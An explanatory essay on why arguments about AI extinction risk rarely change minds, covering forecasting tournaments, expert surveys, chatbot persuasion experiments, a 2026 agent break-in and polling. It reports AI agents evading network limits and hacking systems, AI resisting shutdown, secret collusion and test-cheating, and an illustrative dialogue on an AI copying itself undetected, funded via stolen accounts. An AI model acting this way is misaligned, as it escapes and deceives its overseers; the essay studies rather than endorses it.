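Most of the concerned group's fall from 25 to 20 per cent probably had little to do with the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments had begun to take the danger seriously after GPT-4's release. Only one cited something that sounds like an argument, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five people raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who was correcting a typing error.

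Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other side gave for itself. Both sides knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many separate things to go wrong, that killing literally everyone is hard, and that theories without real examples deserve little weight. Both also knew that the concerned group thought nobody had solved the problem of controlling advanced AI, and that commercial pressure would make companies careless. Some participants still felt that the other side misunderstood them, so the two sides may not have understood each other at a deeper level.

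The project was a hard test of persuasion because the sceptics had already kept their low estimates through one tournament, and anyone that tournament had convinced was ineligible. The result shows that long argument can fail with informed people who have made up their minds, but it provides little evidence about people who have never considered the question.

Other opponents who work together also tend to keep their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had done research with an intellectual opponent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Unlike the forecasters, who had no way to observe 2100, these scholars could run a study together and look at the result.

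### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on 33 of them. A useful crux had to be an event that people could check by 2030. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how worried they would be if it happened. The organisers then worked out how worried they would be if it did not, because consistent estimates must satisfy this equation:

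current estimate = (chance of the event × estimate if it happens) + (chance it does not happen × estimate if it does not)

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly good crux with a concerned person whose current estimate is 25 per cent. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of some reassuring development, which would lower her estimate to 6.2 per cent; without it, her estimate would rise to 29.7 per cent. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates average to her current one (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25).

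The equation also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change his mind. If he puts the risk at 0.1 per cent, he can't consistently think he has more than a 1 in 10 chance of later putting it above 1 per cent, since a tenth of 1 per cent is 0.1 per cent. His low expectation of such a large change follows from his estimate, though it may look like stubbornness.

One of the best cruxes was whether, by 2030, METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The sceptics would worry more if the answer was yes, and the concerned group would worry less if it was no. But for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

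The two groups' best cruxes were mostly different. The concerned group's were about research on controlling AI, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. An advocate who presents the evidence that would change her own mind may therefore fail to address what would change a sceptic's. The near-term economic effects of AI, though often debated in public, hardly mattered to either group.

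Another informative crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. People may defer to their peers, or may reason that someone they trust who has changed his mind has probably learned something. Either way, an advocate who convinces one respected sceptic may indirectly convince several others.

### A dispute about speed

The two groups agreed on more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically important kinds of mental work. The median chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years was 30 per cent among sceptics and 40 per cent in the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping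 the future, with a median answer of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among sceptics.

Under the earlier classification of sceptics, most of these people doubted the urgency and the danger rather than the capability. They expected AI systems to acquire lethal aims less often, and society to respond better. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only part of the gap. When asked whether AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity before 2100, the two groups still gave median estimates of 1 and 32 per cent.

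Rosenberg and colleagues traced these differences to broader worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to mammoths and other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. Both groups knew the other's starting point, and further reading would not show which was right. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of guests on Lex Fridman's technology podcast, likewise found that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in their predictions and their beliefs about causes, and less in their moral values.

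The sceptics were not complacent, even though their estimates were low. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another thought governments should respond in exactly the same way to a 1 per cent chance that most of humanity would die as to a 25 per cent chance. An advocate who spends an hour trying to raise such a sceptic's estimate may be wasting time, because the sceptic might already support a safety law.

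### How the forecasts have aged

These estimates date from before or just after the release of GPT-4, and AI has since advanced faster than almost any of the participants expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the forecasts for the 38 of 172 tournament questions that now have answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 per cent chance, and the specialists 8.6 per cent. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the eventual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists 24.6 per cent.

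The specialists' better record on AI does not show that they were also closer to the truth about extinction. That record covers only four related questions, and the two groups were about equally accurate on all the resolved questions together. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The specialists' record on AI is a reason to distrust the sceptics' timetable, but not their doubts about whether a very capable system would turn on people.

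The Forecasting Research Institute will be able to check more of the tournament's questions in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the specialists 9 per cent. Even a yes would show only that powerful AI had arrived, so the two groups could still disagree about whether it will cause extinction.

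### Experts who have not met the arguments

Most AI experts have never spent 80 hours on AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others exaggerated the risks. People in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

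The two sides overlapped. Some 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can think that campaigners exaggerate the risks and still want somebody to work on them.

Many experts did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different aims would do similar things, such as acquire resources and stay switched on, because these help with almost any aim. It is central to the case that AI could be dangerous, but 63 per cent of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21 per cent said they knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew the concepts were more worried. For example, 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising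 AI systems that outperform their supervisors) thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about AI safety, and the survey cannot show which came first. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion.

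The survey also tested whether reading could change experts' minds. Participants read one of four short texts: Stuart Russell on why advanced AI might pursue the wrong aims, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future, or a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction. Afterwards they were slightly more worried on average, but the change could have been due to chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Readers found Russell's text the most convincing. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and the institute's sceptics made a similar complaint about theories without examples.

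Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, so the survey could reliably detect only a large effect. Reading for less than five minutes is also a poor test of whether knowledge changes minds. The paired debate was a better test, and its sceptics learned the arguments thoroughly without becoming much more worried. The self-described experts at Soares's Harvard talk did not raise their estimates either. Ignorance may explain why some experts ignore the danger, but many others would probably still doubt it if they knew the literature.

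### Conversations that did change minds

In deep canvassing, volunteers go door to door, ask people about a divisive issue and listen without judging the answers. They then exchange stories with them about times when someone treated them unfairly for being different. The first published evidence for the method, in 2014, turned out to be unreliable, and David Broockman and Joshua Kalla helped expose the problems. In 2016 the two political scientists published their own experiment with 501 voters in Miami. A single conversation of about ten minutes made people warmer towards transgender people by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale, and the effect was still there three months later.

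Kalla and Broockman (2020) then tested which part of the conversation changed attitudes. When canvassers talked to voters about unauthorised immigrants and used only arguments, attitudes did not change. When canvassers and voters also exchanged stories, attitudes improved by *d* = 0.08, and the change lasted at least four months. That is a tiny effect, which would put about 53 per cent of the people canvassed above the average of those who were not. AI campaigners could probably use the method to discuss lost jobs or children harmed by chatbots. It is harder to see how it would work for extinction, because nobody has personal experience of it to share.

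Arguments worked much better in an experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group chatted with it about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. About a quarter of the believers ended up doubting the theory. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and found none of them false.

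The follow-up study *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human. People may have listened because a machine seems to belong to no political party, but what the chatbot said apparently mattered more than the fact that it was a machine.

### Correcting a fact and predicting the future

A chatbot can talk people out of a conspiracy theory in ten minutes, yet experts couldn't move each other in eight weeks. This may be because a conspiracy theory is about something that has already happened, and belief in it usually depends on specific claims. Someone who thinks the American government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, may argue that burning jet fuel can't melt steel. The chatbot can reply that steel loses about half its strength well below its melting point, and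 he can check this. Once enough of his arguments have been answered, he has little reason left to believe the theory.

A sceptic who puts extinction risk at 0.1 per cent may have no facts wrong. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, uses a die to explain the uncertainty behind such estimates. You know that one side has a star and two do not, but you can't see the other three. You could put the chance of rolling a star at 1 in 6, counting only the star you know about, or at 4 in 6, counting every side that could have one. Two people who gave these answers would have the same information, and neither could correct the other without seeing the hidden sides. On this view, most uncertainty about AI risk comes from this kind of ignorance rather than from chance.

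Some doubts about AI do come from factual mistakes. A chatbot could quickly correct someone who thinks that no serious scientist worries about extinction, or that no AI system has ever tried to avoid being shut down in a test. That person might then become more worried, or might reply that scientists can be wrong and that the test was artificial. The disagreement would then be about forecasts rather than facts, and Costello's result is only weak evidence of who will change their mind about those.

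### Chatbots that argue for AI risk

The AI Safety and Governance Fund, an American non-profit, has built a chatbot to persuade people that AI threatens humanity. The fund's *AI could end humanity* invites visitors who disagree to try the chatbot, and reports an average score of 4.46 and a median of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. The fund concludes that users moved "nearly halfway" towards completely changing their minds.

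The scores do not show that the chatbot changed people's minds. The question was "How helpful was this?", and the answers ran from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind", so the scale mixed usefulness with persuasion. If ten people who already agreed gave the chatbot 9 for explaining things clearly, and ten sceptics gave it 0, the average would be 4.5 even though nobody had changed their mind. A low score can also come from someone who already agreed. AIGSI and AISGF's *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, an appeal for donations, mentions a user who gave a 0 because they were already convinced. The fund reports no control group, no estimates of risk from before the conversation, and no follow-up. Its advertisements' high click-through rates, around 5 per cent, do not show that anyone who clicked was persuaded.

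The appeal also claims that "when both sides have a chance to present their arguments, our side wins". In the institute's tournament and paired debate, both sides had months to present their arguments, and neither won.

Chatbots may still persuade people. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Participants were assigned to talk for about seven minutes either to an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or animal welfare, or to one that discussed something neutral. The persuasive conversations increased the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also made people somewhat more favourable to the petitions, by 0.15 standard deviations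 in the second experiment.

But the chatbots that changed attitudes most didn't get the most people to sign. Chatbots that supplied a lot of information about the issue were among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at collecting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. A chatbot that could combine every technique, including emotional appeals and getting people to plan when they would act, raised it by 23.7 points. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. With so few versions to compare, a moderate correlation is still possible, but these results give no reason to treat one effect as a measure of the other.

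Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. A group that wants to persuade sceptics could therefore collect many signatures with a chatbot without changing sceptics' minds. How much people said they had learned from a conversation predicted how far that version of the chatbot changed attitudes, but not whether it got people to act. The same may well be true of the AI Safety and Governance Fund's helpfulness ratings.

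The experiments paid people to take part, but someone who sees an advertisement for a chatbot might scroll past it. Signing a petition takes little effort, and a method that works for child poverty may not work for superintelligence. The fund could test this by randomly giving some visitors a neutral chatbot and asking everyone for a risk estimate before the conversation and a month later.

### What users should know

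A chatbot that argues that AI poses a risk doesn't coerce anyone, because users can close the window. Whether it manipulates them depends on what they understand about it and how it chooses its arguments. The fund tells visitors to its website that the chatbot explains why AI threatens humanity. But it describes its work to donors as "automated x-risk-pilling" and says it collects data on which arguments work best with different groups.

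It is fine to answer an engineer's question differently from a parent's. But if the fund keeps whichever arguments score highest, it may end up with arguments that persuade for bad reasons, even if every claim is true and the fund never intended this. A good human advocate who notices that an effective argument is misleading can stop using it. A system that selects only for scores has no such safeguard unless somebody adds one, such as asking critics to check its answers.

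Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them can make it less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss political questions with an AI that was trying to change their views. Some first read a short warning that such systems can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60). Also telling them which side the AI would take made no clear further difference.

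The real reduction may have been larger. The AI usually argued against a person's starting position, so some of the apparent change in both groups was probably regression to the mean, which a warning can't prevent. But the study has not yet been peer reviewed, and Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

Revealing only that the speaker is a machine seems to reduce persuasion less. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports an experiment in which people who thought they were debating an AI moved towards their opponent's view more than people who thought they were debating a human, though being persuaded may have led them to think their opponent was an AI. As with sponsored videos, an honest safety group should disclose both that the speaker is a machine and what it has been instructed to do, even if it then persuades fewer people.

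### Finding a sceptic's crux

A person can discover a sceptic's actual doubt by asking questions, but not by giving a prepared speech. Suppose Ruth, who campaigns for AI safety and puts extinction risk at 25 per cent, meets Daniel, who manages data centres. He tells her the idea is silly because people can always switch an AI off.

Ruth could answer that a clever system would stop them, but she doesn't yet know whether that is his real objection, so she asks what he thinks AI will be able to do in thirty years. He expects it to be better than he is at nearly everything, so she now knows that another impressive test score won't affect him. She asks whether companies would let such systems run for weeks without supervision, and he says of course they would, because it would save money.

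She then asks what would happen if somebody tried to switch one off halfway through a job. Daniel says it would stop, since it is only a program. Ruth mentions experiments in which AI systems tried to avoid being shut down. He has read about them and thinks the testers set up the situation to get that result. She repeats his view back to him, that no system would resist unless someone had pushed it to. Daniel says that isn't quite right, because a system might well resist in small ways, but people would notice long before it mattered.

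His correction has saved them an hour of arguing about whether AI systems can have goals, when his crux is whether people would catch a misbehaving system in time. Ruth asks what would convince him that they might not. After some thought, he says an AI system would have to copy itself, without anyone telling it to, onto computers its owners didn't know about, and stay there undetected for a month.

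Ruth asks Daniel for numbers. He puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of such an escape by 2030, and says it would raise his estimate to 4 per cent. If there were no escape by then, he would lower his estimate only to 0.9 per cent, because a few years without one wouldn't prove much. Ruth points out that these answers are inconsistent, because 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.52. Either his present estimate should be about 1.5 per cent, or one of the other numbers is wrong. He could keep his 1 per cent by lowering the chance of an escape to about 3 per cent. Ruth prefers the higher estimate but leaves the choice to him, and he decides that 1.5 per cent sounds about right.

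Daniel then asks her the same questions. Ruth puts the chance of an undetected escape by 2030 at 50 per cent. An escape would raise her estimate of extinction to 35 per cent, and its absence would lower it to 15. Daniel asks how the copy would pay for its computers. He says that data centres bill for every hour and that, in his experience, somebody queries a strange invoice within days. Ruth had never thought about invoices. She suggests that the system could use stolen accounts, and he agrees, but says that the owners of stolen accounts complain too. She decides that a month in hiding is less likely than she had assumed and lowers her chance of an escape to 40 per cent, which brings her estimate of extinction down to 23 per cent.

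If Ruth had asked questions only to lead Daniel to a conclusion she had already chosen, she would have ignored the invoices, and he would have been right to feel manipulated. Before he leaves, she asks whether he would support a ban on superintelligence. He wouldn't, because he thinks other countries would ignore it. But he would support a law requiring data centres to look for unauthorised copies of AI systems and report any they find, and he has some ideas about how to draft it.

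## How the incidents and insider warnings of 2026 moved opinion

Sceptics like Daniel are waiting for something to happen rather than for a better argument. After the incidents in the summer of 2026, several people inside the AI companies said publicly that they were frightened. If events persuade people whom messages don't, polls from that autumn should differ clearly from polls taken in the spring.

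### A break-in, a resignation, a letter and an essay

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. The agents got around limits on their network access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in hurt nobody, but according to Anews the agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI later called the incident a warning about increasingly capable agents.

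In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of such an outcome within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Many people in the industry supported an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to lead the creation of an international body to slow AI development (described in Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*). Dario Amodei then published an essay in favour of a slowdown, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him that companies should pace development.

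Only the break-in was an event in the sense sceptics usually mean, because outsiders could investigate what the agents had done. The resignation, the letter and the essay were messages, although some came from people with a lot to lose by sending them. The summer is therefore not a clean test of whether events change sceptics' minds more than messages do.

### Volunteers

PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to an October 2026 *Guardian* report that Formosa Deportiva reposted. The doubling implies about 50 sign-ups a week before the break-in, so the week of Coxon's warning had nearly 14 times as many.

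Coxon's warning seems to have recruited far more people than the incident itself, but he spoke after weeks of news about rogue agents and might have had little effect in a quieter year. PauseAI also organised protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which would have attracted volunteers anyway. Emma, who filmed the protest at the London hotel, said that both the break-in and Coxon's resignation had alarmed her before she joined Pull the Plug.

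The sign-ups are good evidence of mobilisation but weak evidence of persuasion, because they include people who had already worried about AI for years as well as former sceptics. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK also noticed a change among strangers. He found handing out leaflets outside a London Underground station easier than ever before, with someone stopping to talk every few minutes. Most wanted to talk about schoolchildren losing the ability to think or about sloppy work at the office, though young people mentioned "killing everyone" more often.

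### The same question, before and after

Pollsters published many striking numbers that September, but most had no earlier figure to compare them with. Our World in Data points out that long-running, comparable polling on AI is rare.

In March, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). Quinnipiac repeated the question in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Reuters and Ipsos asked about AI's effect on society in both August and September (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is the best comparison for concern about extinction, but it covers three years rather than one summer.

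| What people said | Earlier | September 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% | −2 |
| AI is having a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% | +3 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% | +19 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% | −1 |

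General pessimism about AI rose sharply in the year before the break-in and did not rise detectably afterwards. The Reuters/Ipsos increase came after Coxon's warning, but it was small. The September survey had 1,277 respondents, and if the August one was about as large, the margin of error on the difference is nearly 4 points either way.

Comparing different pollsters' results gives a slightly stronger hint of movement. In a Fox News survey in January, 59 per cent of voters thought AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, 64 per cent of adults told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that it was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But two pollsters who word their questions differently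 can easily get results 5 points apart when nobody has changed their mind.

A larger shift had happened three years earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became popular, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 to 52 per cent. It was still 52 per cent in late June 2026, just before the break-in, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). Everyday use of ChatGPT, and the publicity around it, seem to have moved this measure more than any campaign has.

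### Liberals and conservatives

Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction in 2023, but by September 2026 they were 17 points apart. The timing of the change is uncertain, since concern was already rising in YouGov's June 2025 survey. In the Associated Press survey, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered the risks very serious.

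Republicans may be taking their lead from President Trump, who opposes a slowdown, and Democrats may be reacting against him. American voters in the two parties held much the same views on climate change in the late 1990s, then split in a similar way. But the divide over AI is not yet as firm. A CBS News survey from mid-September, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that optimism or pessimism about AI didn't closely follow party or age.

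If the same events alarm liberals and leave conservatives unmoved, campaigners can't rely on the next incident to persuade everyone. They might gain more by finding speakers whom conservatives trust.

### Belief without priority

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters taken just before the summer. Of the respondents, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI that highly, which leaves only about 2 per cent who did both.

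Belief in some risk was still widespread after Coxon's warning. Public First, a London research firm that shares its name with the American campaign group, ran a poll for *Politico* on 13–15 September. In it, 17 per cent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent saw a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). In Quinnipiac's September survey, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But more people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about AI agents acting on their own (33 per cent), even though the summer's best-known incident involved agents acting on their own.

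AI stayed low among voters' priorities. Just before the midterms, Americans' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, according to Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) likewise reported that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. In the New York Times/Siena poll mentioned earlier, fewer than one voter in 200 named AI or data centres as the most important issue. Respondents were asked to name one issue for that question but two for the pre-summer one, so a small rise or fall may have gone unnoticed.

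### Support for particular laws

Most Americans support rules for AI when pollsters propose them. In September, 86 per cent told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But nobody seems to have asked the same question in the spring, so the summer's events may not have changed any minds. Support for action was already high in 2023, when 70 per cent of voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. As with the nuclear freeze before *The Day After*, most people who could easily be persuaded already had been.

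Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the options a poll offers. In the *Politico* poll, 48 per cent wanted to pause development and 31 per cent wanted to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. Many people evidently choose a pause only when the alternative is continuing as before.

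Opinion on competition with China is similarly contradictory. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73 per cent preferred safe development to staying ahead of other countries. Yet most people in the CBS News survey thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. A campaigner could accurately quote the first result and an AI company the second. Most Americans seem to want AI developed both cautiously and faster than China, which may not be possible.

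### Jobs and data centres

Besides the break-in and the warnings, fear for jobs gave people reason to turn against AI in 2026. That fear had been growing for some time. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in June that 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Gallup (2026) put the figure at 79 per cent, and found that it had risen 13 points in one year among adults under 30. In the CBS News survey, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

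Data centres gave people a more local grievance. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 per cent opposed having one in their community, partly because of electricity costs. In November, most Republican voters also opposed having one nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The supporter list of Action to Protect Rural Scotland, a century-old charity better known for defending green belt land, grew from 400 to 4,000 as developers planned at least 21 data centres in Scotland. Its growth was comparable to PauseAI's, without any warning about extinction.

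These explanations can all be partly true. Someone who is angry about her electricity bill may be more willing to believe that AI companies are reckless, and a story about escaped agents may then strengthen that belief. Researchers could have separated the explanations by interviewing the same people in June, August and October and asking which news they had followed. The existing polls surveyed different people each time, so they can show only that average opinion hardly changed.

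### Who changed position

The clearest public change of position came from Stephen Witt, a journalist who has written a book about Nvidia. In a September article for *The New York Times*, he said the incidents had convinced him that the world needed to pause AI research and development. He wrote that AI systems were escaping their containers, colluding in secret and cheating on tests. Witt had not been much of a sceptic about the danger, however. He had written an article for the same newspaper in October 2025 about how AI might end the world, so the incidents seem to have changed his mind about the remedy.

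Yann LeCun has not joined him. LeCun argues that language models learn mainly from text and so lack the understanding of the physical world, the memory and the ability to plan that even a cat has. He expects more capable systems to need a different design, and thinks engineers can build limits into it. He also rejects the idea that intelligence brings a desire to dominate, and compares regulating superintelligence now to regulating jet airliners in 1925. The break-in is some evidence against the claim that present systems can't plan, but it doesn't show that a future design would be uncontrollable. LeCun also has a commercial interest, since he co-founded a company developing an alternative to language models.

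Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the AI industry, doubts that language models will lead to AI as generally capable as people, because they remain unreliable and make things up. He has nonetheless asked Congress to regulate AI, and in 2023 he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. He said on Sam Harris's podcast that year that he had become more concerned, partly because OpenAI and Microsoft had released their chatbots so hastily. Events had already changed his view of the companies, but he still had the same doubts about the technology. An unreliable system breaking into another company is about as consistent with those doubts as with the opposite view.

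The break-in did not settle the crux for either man or for the sceptical forecasters. A sceptic who thinks AI will remain too weak to threaten humanity can still regard the break-in as a serious security failure. Someone who thinks people will catch misbehaving systems can point out that they caught these.

### The administration's response

President Trump rejected a slowdown because he wanted America to lead the AI race and feared that China would gain an advantage. At the end of September he said he wanted companies to "self-police", and six signed a voluntary accord with him. The Republican-led House of Representatives was in recess until November. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but quick action on it was unlikely.

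Two-thirds of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the Associated Press poll, but this may have done him little political harm. A president can safely resist a popular policy if most of its supporters vote on other issues. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported in mid-September that voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on AI, and the later poll found that few people saw an advantage for either party.

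The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who was worried about losing his job to self-driving lorries and also brought up *The Terminator*. He said he could do nothing to control AI and that it was going to evolve. In Witte's terms, he perceived a threat but no remedy.

### How an incident becomes a scare

In "The Social Amplification of Risk" (1988), Roger Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain why some accidents that kill nobody change an industry, while dangers that kill thousands every year attract little attention. They borrowed the idea of a signal passing through a series of amplifiers:

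1. An event happens, and a few people observe it or investigate it.
2. Scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends pass on the news. Each chooses which details to repeat and may make the danger sound greater or smaller.
3. People interpret the news using what they already believe and whom they trust.
4. Their reactions have effects of their own, such as protests, lawsuits, new laws or a fall in a company's share price. These can spread to other companies and technologies, like ripples on a pond.

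An accident has a large effect on public opinion if people take it as a sign of worse to come. People may learn nothing new about trains from a crash that kills many passengers, but a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can make them suspect that its operators don't understand it. The Hugging Face break-in did little physical harm, but it raised the question of what more capable agents would do.

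The framework helps to explain why Coxon's warning brought in so many volunteers. He, the letter's supporters and Amodei told people what an obscure technical incident meant. It may also explain the political split, because conservatives and liberals heard about the incident from different people. But the framework describes scares afterwards better than it predicts them. Critics also objected that "amplification" implies a true level of risk that the public exaggerates. Nobody knows the true level for AI, so neither side can prove that the other is exaggerating or understating it.

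### After Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Decades of polling on nuclear power give evidence of how long such reactions last. In CBS News polls, the share of Americans who approved of building more nuclear power stations fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in April 1979, days after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It was down to about a third in 1986, after the far deadlier explosion at Chernobyl. It had recovered to 57 per cent by 2008, then fell to 43 per cent after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011.

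Gallup, which asked more generally about using nuclear energy, found a much smaller change after Fukushima, from 62 per cent in favour in 2010 to 57 per cent. Support then drifted down to 44 per cent in 2016, without another accident, before returning to 61 per cent in 2025. Cheap fuel probably explains some of the decline, and worries about energy supply probably explain some of the recovery. The sociologist Allan Mazur argued in the early 1980s that opposition to a technology rises and falls with the amount of news coverage, even when it is balanced. If he was right, a reaction would also fade once reporters moved on.

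The reaction lasted much longer in Japan, where the accident happened. For over a decade after Fukushima, more people there opposed restarting the country's reactors than supported it. *Asahi Shimbun* polls first found a majority in favour in February 2023, when energy prices were high.

Laws can outlast the fear that produced them. Within months of the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close all its reactors. When the last three shut in April 2023, 59 per cent of Germans said in a poll for the broadcaster ARD that the decision was wrong. AI safety advocates could take this as a reason to pass a law while people are paying attention, and sceptics as a reason to wait, because a law might stay in force after attention fades even if it is mistaken.

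These accidents released radiation, and two of them forced well over 100,000 people to leave their homes. The break-in did nothing comparable, so its effect on opinion may fade faster. But reactor accidents are usually decades apart, while AI companies release new systems every few months and may have further incidents before people forget the last one.

### Waiting for the next accident

Some people who worry about AI have said they look forward to the next scare, since a harmless one could warn the public before a lethal one. *Common Dreams* quoted a similar but gloomier view, that history suggests nobody will act "until the AI starts killing people". Critics could reasonably find this ghoulish, but advocates can prepare reforms for use after an incident without causing it. A fire-safety inspector who has a better building code ready when a hotel burns down did not start the fire, and the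 code may protect guests at other hotels.

The political scientist John Kingdon called such moments policy windows, because laws that had no chance suddenly become possible. The risk is that a law passed this way may only partly address the event that prompted it. In 1962 the American public learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects abroad, and the outcry helped Congress pass a drug bill that had been stuck for years. The bill's best-known requirement was that companies prove their drugs worked, whereas thalidomide's problem was that it wasn't safe. The law did a great deal of good, but supporters who said it answered the thalidomide disaster were only partly right.

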